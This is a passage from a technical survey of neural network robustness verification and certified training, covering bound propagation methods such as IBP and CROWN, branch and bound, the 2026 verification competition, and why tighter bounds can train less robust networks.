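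For full CROWN, the proof proceeds layer by layer. Tighter intermediate bounds shorten each ReLU's range, and a chord over a shorter range lies closer to the ReLU. The lower line keeps slope 0, or becomes exact if the neuron is stable under the tighter bounds. This argument fails under CROWN's usual rule for choosing the slope, because a shorter range can switch the slope from 0 to 1, as when the range shrinks from $[-2, 1.5]$ to $[-1, 1.5]$. The new lower line is higher for positive inputs but lower for negative ones.

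The theorem does not imply that slope 0 is the best choice. In experiments on ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Lyu and colleagues found that the usual rule generally gave tighter bounds, though neither slope is better for every network.

### Dead neurons and ParamRamp

Even with slope 0, the improvement over IBP on the CIFAR-10 network was only 0.12 percentage points. On an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave bounds one to three orders of magnitude tighter than IBP and CROWN-IBP. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to dead neurons. They define a ReLU as dead for an image if its whole input range around that image is zero or negative.

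Most neurons were dead in the network that Lyu and colleagues trained with IBP, while more than 95% were unstable in an ordinarily trained one. IBP and CROWN both bound a dead neuron exactly, so they can differ only at the few neurons that remain. To test this explanation, they replaced each ReLU in the IBP-trained network with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The gap between IBP and LBP widened as this slope increased. This result supports the explanation, although changing the activation also changes the function the network computes.

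Networks trained with a leaky ReLU from the start show the same effect. For an IBP-trained network with a negative-side slope of 0.01, the verified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 52.02% with IBP and 47.26% with the tighter CROWN-LBP.

Dead neurons make a network easier to certify because they block perturbations. They also block gradients during training and leave most hidden activations at zero, which may limit what the network can represent. Lyu and colleagues therefore designed the parameterised ramp function, or ParamRamp, which also flattens for large inputs:

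$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} \eta z & z < 0 \\ z & 0 \le z \le r \\ \eta z + (1-\eta)r & z > r \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the bending point $r$ separately for each neuron, and $\eta$ is a small slope or zero. A neuron can then resist perturbations by staying on the right-hand flat part, where its output is not zero. In an IBP-trained ParamRamp network, a considerable share of neurons did this.

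The table gives IBP-verified errors. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs with ParamRamp, $\eta$ falls from 0.01 to 0 during training. The Tiny ImageNet run uses $\eta = 0$ throughout.

| Dataset and radius | IBP training, ReLU | IBP training, ParamRamp | CROWN-IBP training, ReLU | CROWN-IBP training, ParamRamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 6.30% | 7.02% | 5.99% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 10.90% | 12.06% | 10.68% |
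| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 47.84% | 46.03% | 45.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 67.26% | 66.94% | 65.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 (WideResNet) | 85.15% | 82.94% | 84.14% | not trained |

ParamRamp helped IBP training more than CROWN-IBP training. On Tiny ImageNet, IBP with ParamRamp even had a lower verified error than CROWN-IBP with ReLU. Some of the improvement comes from the leak alone, since a leaky ReLU on the same schedule reached a verified error of 68.32% with IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With CROWN-IBP training, however, the leaky ReLU's error was 72.28%, which is worse than an ordinary ReLU's. The ReLU figures come from earlier papers, and Lyu and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated runs, so the 0.29-point gain at 2/255 could be noise.

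PGD may underestimate the errors of ParamRamp networks, because a flat activation gives the attack no gradient to follow. On MNIST at 0.4, IBP-trained networks with $\eta = 0$ and $\eta = 0.01$ had almost the same verified error (11.86% and 11.78%), but their PGD errors were 5.18% and 9.76%. The 5.18% may partly reflect a weaker attack, which doesn't affect the verified errors.

ParamRamp adds little time to IBP training. For CROWN-IBP training, the time per epoch rose by a factor of 1.51 on MNIST and 1.86 on CIFAR-10.

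### Optimising the slopes

Every lower slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best slope instead of following a fixed rule. α-CROWN, which members of the auto_LiRPA team released in late 2020, does this by gradient ascent. At each step, it computes the bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clips them to [0, 1].

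In the two-neuron example, the lower bound on the sum was $-2\alpha$, which decreases as the slope $\alpha$ grows, so gradient ascent lowers $\alpha$ to 0 and finds the exact minimum. Unlike the area rule, the gradient depends on later layers, so the best slopes can differ between margins. α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds.

Each step requires another bound computation and a gradient pass. The search can stop at any time, because every intermediate result is a valid bound. By the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, the best α-CROWN bound is at least as tight as IBP's, because slope 0 is among the options. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but starting from slope 0 and keeping the tightest bound found preserves this guarantee.

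### The limit on relaxing neurons separately

Better slopes cannot remove all the looseness. With fixed intermediate bounds, linear programming duality implies that the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the full triangle for every unstable ReLU. No method that relaxes each ReLU using only the range of its own input can give a tighter bound with those intermediate bounds.

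Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They solved the linear programs exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the fast bounds and PGD attacks.

A two-neuron example shows where the remaining looseness comes from. Let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the margin be $2.5 - y$. The true maximum of $y$ is 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1. The upper chords allow each of them an output of 1.5, so $y$ can reach 3 and the margin bound is −0.5. Changing the lower slopes doesn't affect this bound, which uses only the upper chords.

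Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) showed a way past the barrier in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They still relax one ReLU at a time, but they use the ranges of all the variables that feed it. For the first neuron, this gives two upper planes:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \;\le\; 1 + x_1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \;\le\; 1 + x_2$$

The chord is the average of the two planes, so at every point the smaller plane is at least as tight as the chord. The second neuron has the corresponding upper plane $1 - x_2$. Adding $1 + x_2$ and $1 - x_2$ gives $y \le 2$, which is exact and proves a margin of 0.5.

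A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many such planes. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find a violated one in linear time, so a solver can add planes only as needed. They used the relaxation in a linear program and in a faster propagation method, and both verified more cases than comparable methods with a modest increase in computation.

In *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) instead divided the input region, bounded each part separately and kept the worst result. Smaller parts give narrower neuron ranges and therefore tighter lines. In the example, cutting the box at $x_1 = 0$ lowers the upper bound on $y$ from 3 to $8/3$, which is still too high to prove a positive margin. They proved that the relaxation error approaches zero as the parts shrink, and that a suitable finite partition eliminates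 it.

### Branch and bound

The most useful cut is often where a ReLU changes from inactive to active. On each side of the cut, that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. A branch-and-bound verifier makes such cuts one at a time, bounds each side, and cuts again only where the bound is inconclusive.

In the example, cutting at $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ gives one case where the first ReLU is inactive and $y$ is at most 2. In the other case, the relaxation still allows $y = 3$. Cutting that case again at $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ leaves two cases where $y$ is exactly linear and at most 2, so three final cases are enough to prove the margin. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there can be $2^k$ cases, so whether the method is practical depends on how many cuts it needs.

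Each cut also adds a constraint, which ordinary backward substitution cannot use. β-CROWN, introduced in 2021, includes it through a multiplier. If a case requires $z \ge 0$, then subtracting $\beta z$ from the quantity being bounded cannot raise it for any $\beta \ge 0$, so a lower bound on the result remains valid. In the case where both ReLUs are active, for instance, $y = 2x_1$. The minimum of $2x_1$ over the whole box is −2, but

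$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2)$$

and setting both multipliers to 1 gives the exact minimum of 0. β-CROWN optimises these multipliers together with the slopes by gradient ascent. Linear bounds can therefore handle the cuts without a linear programming solver.

### Keeping the shape of the reachable set

Cuts become less effective when the starting bounds are very loose. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates looseness into geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the possible neuron inputs in a larger region, and functional loss, which comes from choosing a poor linear bound over that region. It shows that α-CROWN can eliminate functional loss over a box, so the remaining looseness comes from the box itself.

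In the two-neuron example, the possible pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ form the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. The interval bounds enclose it in a square that includes the impossible point $(2, 2)$. A linear upper bound on $y$ that holds over the square must be at least 4 at that corner, but the constant 2 is a valid upper bound over the diamond.

The affine-image method keeps this shape by describing a layer's inputs as $Wx + b$, with $x$ in the region found for the previous layer. Finding the best linear bound over such a region normally requires semidefinite programming, which optimises under matrix constraints and is too slow for large networks. Chiu and colleagues replace the matrix constraint with a stricter condition on weighted sums of the entries in each row. The bound is still valid, and a GPU can compute the sums efficiently for convolutional layers.

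The main experiments cover perturbations limited in Euclidean length, where boxes are especially loose because the corners of the box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The table shows certified accuracy on networks trained without limiting their sensitivity to input changes. Each network's accuracy under PGD attack is an upper limit on its certified accuracy.

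| Network and Euclidean radius | PGD accuracy | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
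| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

α-CROWN took about 2.5 seconds per image on these networks, and the affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds without branching. β-CROWN averaged 105 to 147 seconds with a limit of 150, so most of its runs were probably still unfinished when time ran out. For these networks, a tighter starting bound was worth more than many cuts from a loose one. Chiu and colleagues also derive the method for other norms, but these results don't show how much it would help in the $\ell_\infty$ box, where they describe existing bound propagation as highly effective.

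### The 2026 verification competition

The annual verification competition tests complete tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. α,β-CROWN uses optimised slopes, branch and bound, and cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, also optimises ReLU slopes and uses branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

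SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, came ninth. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither bound is sufficient. Its rank doesn't directly measure how much branching helps, because the tools entered different sets of benchmarks and the scoring favors wide coverage. Some benchmarks also exclude cases that plain CROWN can prove, which are the easiest for this kind of tool.

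Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, so the difficulty depends partly on how the weights represent the function, not only on how robust it is.

Networks with certified training still cause trouble for complete verifiers. For a benchmark of recent certified networks, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 verification problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs timed out. Two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 had the highest timeout rates:

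| Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column shows the result if every unresolved image is robust. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network could still be more robust.

### Cost and tightness

In the table, "proved" means guaranteed for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, and "measured" means observed on particular networks. CROWN with the usual slope rule has its own row because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

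| Method | Cost | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | about two forward passes | proved: never tighter than the slope-0 methods below; measured: close to them on an IBP-trained network |
| CROWN-IBP, slope 0 | IBP plus one backward row per class | proved: at least as tight as IBP |
| LBP, slope 0 | one linear pass, with coefficients for every input coordinate | proved: at least as tight as IBP |
| CROWN-LBP, slope 0 | LBP plus one backward row per class | proved: at least as tight as LBP and CROWN-IBP |
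| CROWN, slope 0 | a backward pass for each layer | proved: at least as tight as all the methods above |
| CROWN, usual rule | the same as CROWN with slope 0 | measured: usually tighter than slope 0 after ordinary training, but often much looser than IBP after IBP training |
| α-CROWN | a bound and a gradient for each optimisation step | proved: with the best slopes, at least as tight as CROWN, and equal to the linear program for the same fixed intermediate bounds |
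| Joint relaxation of a neuron's inputs | extra planes, added as needed | proved: at least as tight as the linear program for the same intermediate bounds |
| Affine image | about 2 to 10 times α-CROWN's time on the five networks above | measured: much tighter than α-CROWN for Euclidean perturbations |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | one optimised bound per case, with exponentially many cases at worst | proved: can settle every case given enough time; measured: many timeouts on some certified networks |

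## Why tighter bounds can train less robust networks

Training with a tighter bound often produces a network with lower certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training and measured it for five bounds. They first scored each bound's tightness on a normally trained MNIST network. They computed the percentage of test images that the bound certified at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. The highest possible score is 7. IBP scored 0.73, which means it certified about 10% of the images on average over this range, and CROWN scored 3.36, or about 48%.

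They then trained the same architecture with each bound and certified each network at a radius of 0.3, using the same bound as in training. DeepZ is the relaxation with the parallel lower line. The new relaxation, hBox, treats affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly, as CROWN does, but bounds an unstable ReLU by the constants 0 and $u$, as IBP does.

| Training bound | Tightness score | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
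|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% |

The CROWN network is less robust than the IBP network, so its low certified accuracy is not due only to the verifier. Given its PGD accuracy, no verifier could certify more than 84.3%, while IBP certifies 86.8% for its own network. The limit for the DeepZ network is 87.0%, so it could be as robust as the IBP network.

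### Where the paradox appears

IBP also came first on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and a convolutional Fashion-MNIST network. The CROWN-IBP bound led only on a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, by 0.7 points.

Some of these differences are less certain than they look. On a fully connected MNIST network, IBP certified 74.0% and the CROWN-IBP bound 70.5%, but the IBP figure was the best of ten runs with different random seeds, which averaged 70.7%. With twice the learning rate, IBP certified only 61.1%, while the CROWN-IBP bound certified 70.3%. The result for the convolutional network in the table is much more certain. IBP stayed at least eight points ahead of CROWN, DeepZ and the CROWN-IBP bound across eleven other choices of initialisation, regularisation, optimiser, learning rate and training set size.

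The paradox also depends on the perturbation radius. At a radius of 0.1 on the fully connected MNIST network, DeepZ certified 92.5% and IBP 89.5%. In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a small CIFAR-10 network at a range of radii and found that the order reversed as the radius grew. The table shows verified errors.

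| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP bound throughout | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% |

CROWN-IBP training shows the same dependence. At 2/255, Lee and colleagues got a verified error of 46.22% when they kept the linear bound and 52.26% when they moved to the IBP bound during training. At 8/255, keeping the linear bound gave 73.34%, while the published network that moved to IBP had 66.94%.

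### What a perfect optimiser would do

Suppose bound $r_1$ is at least as tight as bound $r_2$ on every network, and let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r)$ be the share of a fixed set of images that $r$ certifies for weights $\theta$. Jovanović and colleagues prove that

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_2)$$

$r_1$ certifies every image that $r_2$ does when the network uses the weights that are best for $r_2$. With its own best weights, $r_1$ certifies at least as many, so a perfect optimiser would never certify fewer images by using the tighter bound.

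hBox and IBP are the only pair in the first table for which this condition is known to hold. Their gap on the convolutional network is small, and it shrank to 0.7 points when both methods used half the learning rate. On the fully connected network, however, hBox certified 57.0% against IBP's 74.0%. CROWN with its usual slope rule can be looser than IBP, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem also leaves out generalisation. It compares the best weights for one set of images, so a tighter bound could fit the training images better and still do worse on the test images. The training curves of Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 suggest that the problem is optimisation instead. At the start, the verified training loss, measured with each method's own bound, was 1.64 with IBP, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 0.85 with the polytope. By the time the radius had reached its target, IBP had the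 lowest training loss of the three.

### IBP bounds tighten during training

The tightness score is measured on an ordinarily trained network, and the bounds rank differently once training has adapted the weights. IBP has the lowest tightness score, but the IBP network has the smallest gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy in the first table, at 2.9 points, compared with 14.1 for the CROWN network and 17.2 for the DeepZ network.

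With two affine layers, each entry of $W_2 W_1$ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output. IBP's radius $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$ equals the true radius only if the contributions to each entry never have opposite signs. In an untrained network they usually do, so the weights have to change for IBP to be exact. With 100 hidden neurons and independent standard Gaussian weights, the absolute contributions add up to about 64 on average, while the absolute value of their sum averages about 8. The interval is therefore about eight times too wide, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of hidden neurons.

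*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies this for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. It proves that, at initialisation, IBP bounds are looser in wider and deeper networks, and that IBP training tightens them. It also derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the weights for the bounds to be exact, and shows that these conditions strongly regularise the network.

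In a two-layer network with no zero weights, if all the paths between each input and output agree in sign, every output must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or with exactly the opposite pattern. For example, one output cannot rise with both $x_1$ and $x_2$ while another rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$. Setting some weights to zero removes this restriction, but it also removes connections.

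In experiments on ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that every IBP-based training method led to high tightness, and that methods without IBP did not increase it. This fits the results of Jovanović and colleagues, in which IBP could not certify any MNIST image at a perturbation radius of 0.3 for either of the two networks trained with CROWN.

These restrictions on the weights rule out fewer functions than one might expect. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that networks with IBP certificates can approximate any continuous function to any precision. A network with loose interval bounds can therefore have a counterpart that computes nearly the same function but has tight bounds. Their result doesn't guarantee that the counterpart is of practical size or that gradient descent would find its weights.

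### Do linear bounds shrink the weights too much?

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise the network at large radii. To support this, they trained a small MNIST network while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked a norm of its second convolutional layer. The norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron, so it limits how much the layer can widen a box. With the convex adversarial polytope, the norm did not grow, and it began to fall at a radius of about 0.2, around the same time as the verified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the verified error rose little.

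This result covers only one layer of one network, and small weights may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. Lee and colleagues suggest that a tight bound fits the network closely to the small radii of early training, and that the optimiser then fails to reach weights that suit a larger radius. In that case, shrinking the weights would be an easy way to keep the bounds narrow. Mao and colleagues also found that IBP regularises the network, so if strong regularisation alone lowered certified accuracy, IBP should have the same problem.

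### Jumps in the loss

Changing a weight slightly can change a CROWN bound by a large amount. To see this, add a bias $b$ to both neurons of the earlier two-neuron example:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + b)$$

With $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, both neurons have inputs between $b - 2$ and $b + 2$. For a small negative $b$, the lower limit is larger in size than the upper one. CROWN then chooses slope 0, and the lower bound on $y$ is 0, which is exact. For a small positive $b$, it chooses slope 1, and the bound becomes

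$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 + 2b \;\ge\; 2b - 2$$

As $b$ passes zero, the bound drops from 0 to −2, although the true minimum stays at 0. The gradient does not reflect this drop, because the bound is flat when $b$ is just below zero and rises with $b$ just above zero.

Fixing the slope moves the jump elsewhere. The table shows the lower bound on $y$ for several rules, near the values of $b$ where something changes.

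| $b$ | Exact | IBP | CROWN's rule | Slope 0 | Slope 1 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.98 | −0.01 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.02 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −1.98 | 0 | −1.98 | −0.99 |
| 1.99 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

With slope 0 throughout, the bound jumps at $b = 2$, where both neurons become stable and the exact function replaces the constant. hBox jumps there for the same reason. With slope 1 throughout, the bound jumps at $b = -2$, where the neurons become inactive. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights of any network. DeepZ is continuous because its slope $u/(u-l)$ tends to 1 as $l$ approaches zero and to 0 as $u$ approaches zero, so the relaxation approaches the exact function in both cases.

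Jovanović and colleagues also looked for sudden jumps in the loss during training by moving the weights a short way along the gradient in 500 steps. hBox had jumps mainly at the start, when many neurons were becoming stable, and CROWN had them for longer. Networks that had finished training with CROWN or hBox had few jumps left, but their certified accuracy was poor. They suggest that the damage had happened earlier in training.

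To test how much the jumps matter, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP in two ways. One version widens every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount $\omega$ on each side. The other widens it by an amount between 0 and $\omega$ that follows a sawtooth pattern, so its bounds are tighter but discontinuous. A second parameter, $F$, sets how often the jumps occur. The table shows mean certified accuracy on MNIST over four runs.

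| Widening | $\omega = 0.01$ | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no jumps | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1$ | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 10$ | 85.8% | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 100$ | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 300$ | 86.2% | 79.0% | 24.9% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1000$ | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps do less harm than the extra tightness does good, but many large ones make training fail completely (a network that always predicts the same digit gets 11.3%). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the jumps, though, because the sawtooth also makes the limits change $1 + \omega F$ times as fast as the original ones between jumps. With $\omega = 2$ and $F = 300$, this factor is 601 at every ReLU layer, which could make training fail by itself.

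### Sensitivity to small weight changes

DeepZ is continuous and tight, but it certified no more than CROWN on the convolutional MNIST network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to a second property, which they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient and treat the output bounds as functions of $\delta$. Sensitivity is the highest polynomial degree that can appear in the numerator or denominator of these functions.

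For IBP and hBox the sensitivity is 1, because their limits only go through linear layers and ReLUs and so remain piecewise linear in $\delta$. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by the chord's slope $u/(u-l)$, which is itself a fraction that depends on $\delta$. The next affine layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree by the number of neurons. With $M$ neurons per layer and $B$ further blocks of a ReLU and an affine layer after the first, the degree can reach

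$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$$

For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where $B = 1$, this is 60,000. The CROWN-IBP bound takes its slopes from interval limits, which stay linear in $\delta$, and its degree can reach 20,100.

The biased example shows the mildest form of the effect. With the parallel slope, the lower bound on $y$ while the neurons are unstable is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b+2)(b-1)$, a parabola with its minimum at $b = -0.5$. An optimiser maximising this bound increases $b$ if it starts above −0.5. If it starts below, it decreases $b$ and stops at $b = -2$, where both neurons are dead.

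However, a high possible degree is weak evidence of a rough loss, because a sum of many fractions that barely change has a high degree and can still be almost straight. The sensitivity that Jovanović and colleagues plot during training comes from the same formula, applied to the number of layers with unstable neurons, so it does not measure the shape of the loss. They show gradient descent getting stuck on a DeepZ bound and falling off a cliff on a CROWN bound, but in small random networks chosen because they illustrated the problem best.

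The certified accuracies don't show clearly whether discontinuity or high sensitivity does more harm. On the convolutional MNIST network, hBox (discontinuous, low sensitivity) beats DeepZ (continuous, high sensitivity) by 14 points, but on the fully connected one it loses by 7.

### Smoothness of the loss

Lee and colleagues measured roughness directly by recording, during training on CIFAR-10, how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. With IBP, the variations stayed small throughout. The gradient was unstable early in the ramp-up with the polytope and midway through it with the CROWN-IBP bound.

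Their theoretical explanation concerns the vector $a$ in the linear bound $a^\top x' + d$ that backward substitution produces. They derive an upper limit on how far the loss gradient can change between two settings of the weights. Two terms in this limit depend on how $a$ and its derivatives vary with the weights, and these terms vanish for IBP, which has no such vector. Because the result is only an upper limit, it shows that IBP's gradient is steady but not that the other gradients must be unsteady. The derivation also assumes a degree of smoothness. Jovanović and colleagues object that CROWN, hBox and the CROWN-IBP bound lack this smoothness because they are discontinuous. The survey *SoK* (2020) lists the loss-landscape explanation as a conjecture.

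Lee and colleagues tested the idea by constructing a bound meant to be both tight and smooth. Like CROWN-IBP, it takes its intermediate bounds from IBP. For the lower slopes in the backward pass, it starts from random values and takes one large gradient step towards a tighter bound, which sends each slope to 0 or 1. Most go to 0, and $a$ changes more slowly with the weights when fewer slopes are nonzero. Setting every slope to 0 gave an even smoother loss but worse networks, which Lee and colleagues attribute to looser bounds.

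On the small CIFAR-10 network, the new bound had a lower verified error than all three earlier methods at every radius except 2/255, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This supports the hypothesis, but the method changes tightness and smoothness together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. On a deeper network at 8/255, its verified error was 68.44%, compared with 70.86% for IBP. CROWN-IBP training that ends on IBP had a lower verified error, 66.94%, but its clean error was three points higher.

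### Attempts to repair the relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues searched more systematically. They combined possible upper and lower lines for active, inactive and unstable ReLUs, and discarded the combinations that were invalid or clearly worse than another. They then trained two MNIST networks with each remaining combination, and none did better than IBP.

The biased example shows why the repairs tend to fail. Using slope 1 for every unstable neuron removes CROWN's switch but creates the jump at $b = -2$. Keeping the line $z$ as the lower bound for inactive neurons also removes that jump and makes the bound continuous, but at $b = -2.01$ the bound is −6.02 for a sum that is always zero. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN. If unstable neurons use slope 0 instead, bounding active neurons from below by the constant $l$ removes the jump at $b = 2$, but in this example the result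 is exactly the IBP bound.

Making hBox continuous loosened it so much that its tightness score fell to 0.00. Jovanović and colleagues also tried switching gradually between CROWN's two slopes, and taking the intermediate bounds from IBP to reduce sensitivity. Other researchers kept the existing relaxations and changed the training procedure, as in COLT, which adds adversarial attacks.

### Smoothing the loss directly

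If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let the tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights by its average over random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta + \eta)$$

They prove that $L_\sigma$ is continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as $L$ doesn't grow too fast, even if $L$ has jumps. In the biased example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed CROWN bound at $b = 0$ is about −0.92 and its slope is about −7, so gradient descent can now respond to the drop.

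Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so the first of their two methods, PGPE, estimates the average's gradient by sampling. It changes the weights by $\eta$ and by $-\eta$, compares the two losses, and repeats this for 128 pairs. It needs no gradient of the bound. They trained networks of 5,000 to 7,000 weights this way and certified every network with the same complete verifier, whichever bound was used in training. The table shows certified accuracy with ordinary gradients and with PGPE.

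| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row. This reversal is partly due to IBP getting worse, and IBP with ordinary gradients is still the best of all at the two larger radii. The PGPE runs also began from an adversarially trained network, which isn't adapted to interval bounds, while the ordinary runs began from an initialisation designed for IBP. The starting network can matter a great deal. In one MNIST ablation, it already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and 304 GPU-hours of PGPE raised that to 94.19%.

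The clearest case is a network with only 1,100 weights, trained on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1. With ordinary gradients, CROWN training reached 68.47% certified accuracy and IBP training reached 82.46%. With PGPE, CROWN training reached 85.00%. PGPE needs no gradient of the bound, so Balauca and colleagues could also train with α-CROWN, using one step of slope optimisation. This gave 85.15%, too close to 85.00% to count as an improvement without repeated runs.

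Their second method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gradients misses jumps. In the biased example at $b = 0$, half the samples have slope 0 and half have slope 2, so the average is 1. This has the wrong sign, because the smoothed bound falls steeply there.

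RGS nevertheless worked well on larger networks at small radii. The table shows certified accuracy for a five-layer convolutional network. MTL-IBP, a newer method, combines IBP with adversarial attacks.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | not reported | 19.73% |

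On CIFAR-10, CROWN with ordinary gradients accounted for most of the improvement over IBP, and RGS added 1.75 points. Because RGS cannot detect jumps, its benefit probably comes from averaging out small-scale roughness or from the general effect of adding noise to the weights, rather than from removing discontinuities. On the 1,100-weight network, RGS reached only 82.66%, compared with 85.00% for PGPE, so jumps may matter more there, though Balauca and colleagues attribute the difference to PGPE working best with few weights.

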